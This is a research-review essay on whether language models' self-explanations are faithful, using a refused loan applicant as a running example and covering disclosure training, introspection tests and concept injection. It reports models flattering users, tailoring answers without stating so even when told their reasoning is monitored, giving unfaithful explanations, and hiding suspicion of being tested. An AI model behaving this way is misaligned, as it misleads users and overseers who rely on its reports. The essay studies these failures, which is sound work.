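Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, started near zero and reached up to 0.664, and up to 0.691 on kinds of question they hadn't trained on. When the researchers trained the models only to predict whether an insertion would change their answer, the models became good at it but still seldom mentioned the influential words in their explanations. They needed a separate reward for disclosure, which helps explain why models leave things out. What they learned also transferred poorly between types of influence. Training on inserted words gave Llama, but not Qwen, some ability to disclose a user's stated opinion, and training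 on opinions didn't help either model with inserted words.

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, trained models to give accurate general descriptions of their behaviour. In one experiment, a model learned to imitate 100 biased coins, each with its own name and its own probability of heads. It could produce realistic sequences of flips for coins whose bias it couldn't state correctly. The researchers then rewarded the model for stating a probability p that fitted its own flips, using the score

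h × log p + t × log(1 − p)

for a sequence with h heads and t tails. With seven heads and three tails, for example, the best answer is 0.7. For ten coins that the researchers had left out of this training, the match between stated and actual bias rose from an R² of 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect. Training on the true biases did about equally well, so the researchers lost little by letting the model's behaviour supply the answers.

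In their other experiment, Llama 3.1 8B wrote rules describing how it handled various kinds of risky request. Before training, it wrote that it wouldn't respond to requests involving discrimination, but it complied when a user asked for an argument that people should ignore non-Western thinkers. The researchers rewarded it for rules that matched its responses, using copies of the model with different ethical outlooks as judges. After training, a separate model given the rules predicted its refusals with 92% accuracy, up from 36%.

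Developers can also make a model's decisions match its explanations by changing the decisions. Pres and colleagues did this by training the model to behave as its rules described. Its failure rate on a standard test of harmful requests fell from 15.0% to 0.5%, without a substantial rise in refusals of harmless ones. The training acts something like the pressure a loan officer feels to act on the reasons he has given. It doesn't make explanations of earlier decisions more accurate, and it would be a bad idea if the stated policy only described how the lender would like to appear.

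### Social pressure

In 2017, Doshi-Velez and colleagues listed freedom from social pressure as a strength of AI systems. The lender's formula is free of it and gives Ana the same score whoever is watching. But a language model's training often rewards answers that people like, and one result is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. Young cites Sharma and colleagues, who found that five leading AI assistants consistently shifted towards answers that users had suggested. In Young's own experiment, the professor's opinion accounted for 2,034 of the 10,276 switches to a wrong answer.

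Whether a model's decisions and explanations change to suit the listener matters more to a court than whether the model feels pressure. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The models also received evidence of the user's views, for example that the user was liberal or conservative. This evidence was either a plain summary or a set of emails or a browsing history from which the model had to infer the views. It appeared either in the user's message or as the result of a search the model had apparently made.

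The researchers counted how often an answer took the user's side, and how often the reasoning stated an intention to adapt the answer to the user. They combined the two as

unrecorded rate = share of answers on the user's side × (1 − share of those that state the intention)

For example, if half of the answers took the user's side and 60% of those stated the intention, the unrecorded rate would be 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%.

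All 15 models stated the intention less often when they had to infer the user's views, and less often when the evidence came from a search than when it came from a message. The difference between the two sources ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B, although the wording of the evidence was identical. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably eliminate this difference.

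These figures only roughly measure how much the models tailored their answers to the user. Depending on the condition, 43% to 58% of answers took the user's side, and some would have done so anyway. The researchers reduced this problem by using only questions on which the model had taken no firm position without the evidence, but an answer can still match the user's views by coincidence. The cases in which a model wrote that it would adapt its answer are clearer evidence, and they are enough to show that the 2017 claim doesn't hold for language models in general.

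A model could adapt its explanation as well as its decision, which is a danger for Ana. A lender could test for this by asking the model to explain the same refusal in two separate conversations, saying in one that Ana is asking and in the other that a regulator is. The two explanations may reasonably emphasise different facts. But if the explanation given to Ana is that her missed payment made no difference, and the one given to the regulator is that it was decisive, at least one is false. The lender could find out which by rerunning her application without the missed payment.

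## Whether a model's self-report draws on its own internal states

A model can describe its reasons accurately without observing them. Suppose a language model refuses Ana a loan and gives her debt as the main reason. That explanation might draw on some internal record of how her debt affected the decision, or the model might have inferred it from her application and what usually worries lenders, as an outside observer could.

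The observer lacks privileged access, meaning information about one's own processing that isn't available to someone who sees only one's behaviour. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you can notice without watching yourself or consulting other evidence.

### Comparing a model with an outsider

Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each word. Some models can write a sentence and then say whether their temperature was high or low. Song and colleagues found in 2025 that these reports, though they look like introspection, follow the style of the sentence. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback*, a model that has just written a "crazy" sentence generally reports a high temperature whatever the real setting, and another model reading the same text judges the temperature just as well. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review,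 reports that models predicted their own temperature no better than they predicted other models'.

Felix Binder and colleagues introduced a stricter comparison in 2024. They trained two models on the same records of how the first one behaves, then asked both to predict what it would do in new cases. The measure is

advantage = accuracy of the model about itself − accuracy of the outsider about that model

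If a model and an outsider with the same records of its past decisions both predict its new decisions correctly 80% of the time, the model has learned about itself from the records, as anyone could. If the model is right 85% of the time and the outsider 80%, the records don't explain the extra 5 points. Binder and colleagues found that models do have an advantage. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that a model could get this advantage by simulation, working through the new case and reporting the answer it reaches. A loan officer can similarly predict his decision on an imaginary application by deciding it, without learning anything about why he decides as he does.

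A model can also appear to have an advantage in reporting on itself because of how similar it is to the models it is compared with. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect about Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), Song, Hu and Mahowald asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. If a model were drawing on its own knowledge of language, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match another model's. The researchers concluded that the models weren't drawing on their own knowledge in this way. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) describes the same work as showing that similarity between models largely explained any apparent advantage.

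A model may be able to pass even a test built from its own activations without having access to them. In an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B read short descriptions of people's actions, each with a label calculated from the model's own activations, and then predicted the labels of new descriptions well. Singh and colleagues gave the same number of examples to a simple classifier that saw only the initial numerical codes for the words, before the model had processed them, and the classifier did at least as well. When Singh and colleagues used labels unrelated to the meaning of the text, Llama did little better than it would have by always picking the more common label.

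### Training models to explain their own workings

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) made the comparison for explanations as well as predictions. They used existing methods to find the right answers to three kinds of question about a target model, then trained various models, including a copy of the target, to give those answers. They did not change the target itself.

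In the first task, the explainer received a direction from the activations of the target, Llama 3.1 8B, in place of a word and had to describe what kind of text activates it. The table gives two scores out of 100. The first is a language model's rating of how well the descriptions matched existing labels for features that the explainers hadn't trained on. The second measures how well the descriptions predicted which words would produce a given activation, using complete activations from ordinary text.

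| Explainer of Llama 3.1 8B | Match with feature labels | Prediction for complete activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (a copy of the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B (its predecessor) | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (the chat version) | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, not aligned | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, aligned | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

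The copy outperformed a model almost nine times its size, so general ability wasn't decisive. But the predecessor, a different model, did as well as the copy.

Alignment here means translating between two models' activations. The 70B model's activations are lists of a different length from the small model's, so the researchers needed a conversion step. This step started with random numbers in the unaligned version, but in the aligned version they first trained it to turn the small model's activations into the large model's activations for the same text. Alignment closed more than four-fifths of the gap between the large model and the copy on feature labels, and a little over half of the gap on complete activations.

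Li and colleagues take their results as evidence of privileged access, but a narrower conclusion seems safer for this task. Every explainer received the activation, so none had information that the others lacked. The copy had a compatible way of representing the activation, which doesn't make it good at introspection. The compatibility is still useful. With only 0.8% of the training features, the copy reached between 71% and 89% of its final scores, while Qwen reached between 24% and 66% of its own, lower final scores.

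The other two tasks are closer to Ana's question. In one, the explainer had to predict the result of activation patching, such as how the target would complete "Paris is the capital of" after someone inserts an activation from the same sentence about Rome. In the other, the target answered a multiple-choice question that came with a hint, and the explainer had to say what the answer would be without the hint. A prediction counted only if it was right about both whether the answer would change and what it would be.

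| Task and target | Explained by a copy of itself | Explained by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Patching, Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 54.1% |
| Patching, Llama 3.1 8B | 48.6% | 41.7% |
| Deleting the hint, Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% |
| Deleting the hint, Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8% | 56.7% |

Each model was better at explaining itself. Without training, Qwen got only 5.0% of the patching questions and 8.9% of the hint questions right. The trained Qwen explainer also seems to have relied little on the activation. When the researchers trained one without the activation, the patching score fell only from 64.0% to 59.9%, still above Llama's score with it. Simulation could explain much of the advantage on the hint questions, because a copy of Qwen can answer the question without the hint and will usually agree with Qwen.

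Karvonen and colleagues ran a broader test on the same two models and found no advantage for a model predicting its own behaviour. They asked about thousands of real edits to prompts rather than one kind of hint, including, for example, whether renaming a variable would remove a mistake. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on 23,944 examples of each model's behaviour and tested them on more than a thousand new ones. Each model predicted the effects of edits on the other model as well as that model did. Claude Opus 4.8, which had no such training and saw only the conversation and the proposed edit, did about as well as either or slightly better.

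They aren't sure why their result differs from Li and colleagues'. Privileged access may be fragile, since Binder and colleagues also failed to find it for hints when they used a different pair of models. Or a model may have to learn how it generally behaves before it can benefit from private information, and that learning takes longer when the questions are varied. Their test is more relevant than Li and colleagues' to explanations of ordinary decisions, because nobody planted the causes.

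### Injecting a concept

None of these comparisons controls what is happening inside the model when it reports on itself. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this by changing the model's internal state and asking whether it noticed. To get a pattern for "bread", he recorded the activations when a Claude model read "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then added the pattern to the activations in an unrelated conversation:

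h′ = h + αv

where h is the original activation, v is the pattern and α is the strength. The conversation contained nothing about bread. It told the model that researchers might inject a thought, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.

Lindsey set four criteria for introspection. The model's report must be accurate. It must also be grounded, meaning that it would have been different if the state had been different. A model that describes itself as a transformer because its training text included that fact is accurate but not grounded. The state must influence the report internally, so a model that works out its state by rereading its own output doesn't qualify. Finally, the model must represent the state as its own before reporting it. If injecting the concept "love" simply pushes the model to finish "I am thinking about" with "love", the model hasn't recognised its state.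 Lindsey therefore asked the model whether there was an injected thought, and counted a success only if it reported one before mentioning the word. He acknowledges that this is only indirect evidence for the fourth criterion.

Lindsey tested nine Claude models. The most successful, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 from 2025, detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer. In 100 trials without an injection, they never reported one. In most failed trials, the model denied detecting anything, though some denials mentioned the concept. After an injection of "ocean", for example, one model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. Very strong injections produced garbled text. When Lindsey didn't explain the set-up and only asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had recognised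 the concept.

Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the one in which people defended photographs they hadn't chosen. He put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 usually called the word an accident. If he had also injected the "bread" pattern into the activations preceding the word, the model tended to accept the word as intentional and explain why. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state, whereas people in the photograph experiment seem to have ignored theirs. But the result also shows that an injected internal state can lead to a false claim of intention.

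### How models detect an injection

Researchers have since reproduced the effect in models they can examine freely. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested 500 concepts on Gemma 3 27B, which detected about 39% of injections with no false alarms. Some internal features, called gates, make "No" the default answer. An injected concept activates many features earlier in the network that suppress the gates, allowing the model to output "Yes". Resetting the gates to their normal values cut detection to about 10%.

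This mechanism comes mainly from the later stages of training. Before those stages, Gemma claimed to detect an injection about as often when there was none as when there was one. Another model, OLMo, first showed real detection when it began training on comparisons between better and worse answers. Training can also hide the ability. When the researchers removed the internal direction that makes Gemma refuse requests, detection at a lower injection strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%.

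A model's self-report also depends on how it is prompted. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during the first exchange of a conversation, removed them, and then asked the model whether a concept had been injected. It gave "yes" a probability of 0.3%. After it read a document explaining how a model might have access to its earlier states, the probability was 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without one. Evidence of the injection was often clear in the model's later layers but faded just before the output. However, the same document reduced Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, where chance is 50%. A single set of instructions therefore can't be relied on to bring out whatever ability a model has.

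In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept at one of ten places in a text, or nowhere, and asked the model to name the place or answer "none", a harder task than the yes-or-no question. Three small open models named the right place 44% to 66% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten. One set of components affected whether a model reported any place, and another helped select which. When the researchers gave the two sets evidence of different places, the model usually named the place indicated by the second set's evidence.

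These results are better than Lindsey's, but the researchers had chosen concepts that the models located well in earlier trials. The reports were also sensitive to irrelevant details. When the ten places were labelled with digits in random order, Llama 3.1 8B reported an injection in 87% of the trials that had none.

### Disputes about what the reports mean

An injection could make a model say "yes" without the model recognising anything. Theia Vogel and others have studied how the tendency to answer "yes" changes with the prompt and the injection. Godet found that injections pushed one model towards "yes" about as much on questions such as whether 1 + 1 = 3 as on questions about introspection. Lindsey saw no such increase on unrelated questions in Opus 4.1. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found almost no increase on plain factual questions, but on questions that often confuse people, such as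 whether snakes have eyelids, the increase was sometimes larger than on questions about introspection. Zou and colleagues' task avoids the problem because the model has to pick out one of ten places, and a bias towards "yes" doesn't help with that.

Morris and Plunkett describe a more general version of this worry, which they call causal bypassing. An intervention might cause a correct report without acting through the state the report describes. They still consider the detection of injected thoughts the strongest existing test against it, because a pattern for "bread" isn't directly connected to the idea of being injected.

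A model might also detect that something is wrong and invent the rest, as Lederman and Mahowald's *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues. They found that open models could often tell that something unusual had happened but then made up the concept. The experiments on Gemma fit this, because the model used separate mechanisms to detect a concept and to name it. Even with its refusals removed, it detected 63.8% of injections but both detected and named only 24.1%.

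Singh and colleagues also questioned the detection result. They added trials without an injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a particular concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often classified these as injections. Even when the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, the models couldn't reliably tell manipulated prompts from injections. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be responding to anything irregular. A one-line program could also report an altered activation whenever the activation's size passed a threshold, but we wouldn't call that introspection.

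Zou and colleagues reply that detecting a change in one's own activations is introspection if the report meets Lindsey's criteria. Part of this dispute is about how to use the word "introspection". Someone who wants an explanation needs to know what changed, and a report can reliably detect a change without identifying it.

Lindsey himself raises the most serious difficulty in applying these results, which is that injection puts a model in a state it would never reach in training or normal use. When a model refuses Ana because of her debt, the debt is an ordinary part of her application, so there may be nothing unusual to detect. Karvonen and colleagues give a similar reason why tools for reading activations can find a planted motive but didn't help with ordinary prompts.

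### Asking the model that made the decision

So far, Ana has little reason to trust an explanation more because it comes from the model that refused her. Most of the models in the experiments are small or more than a year old, and current ones might do better. But even a high detection rate for injected concepts wouldn't show that a model can tell whether her debt or her missed payment led to the refusal. A model's denial that her district played a part would also be weak evidence, because the model may have failed to detect the influence, as Opus 4.1 failed to detect most injections.

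A lender could instead give a second model Ana's application, the decision and the results of a few reruns, and ask it to write the explanation. Karvonen and colleagues' evidence suggests that the lender would lose nothing by using the second model. The best reason to train the deciding model instead is that it may need fewer examples, as Li and colleagues' copies did. Li and colleagues also warn that in high-stakes cases people must check such explanations by more rigorous methods, including experiments on the model.

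Introspection would be more valuable for questions that rerunning the model can't easily settle, such as whether it treated Ana's application as a test rather than a real one. Developers already use tools that read a model's activations to look for signs that it suspects a test but doesn't say so. Karvonen and colleagues point out that nobody has the right answers to compare the tools' results with, so it is hard to know how far to trust those results.
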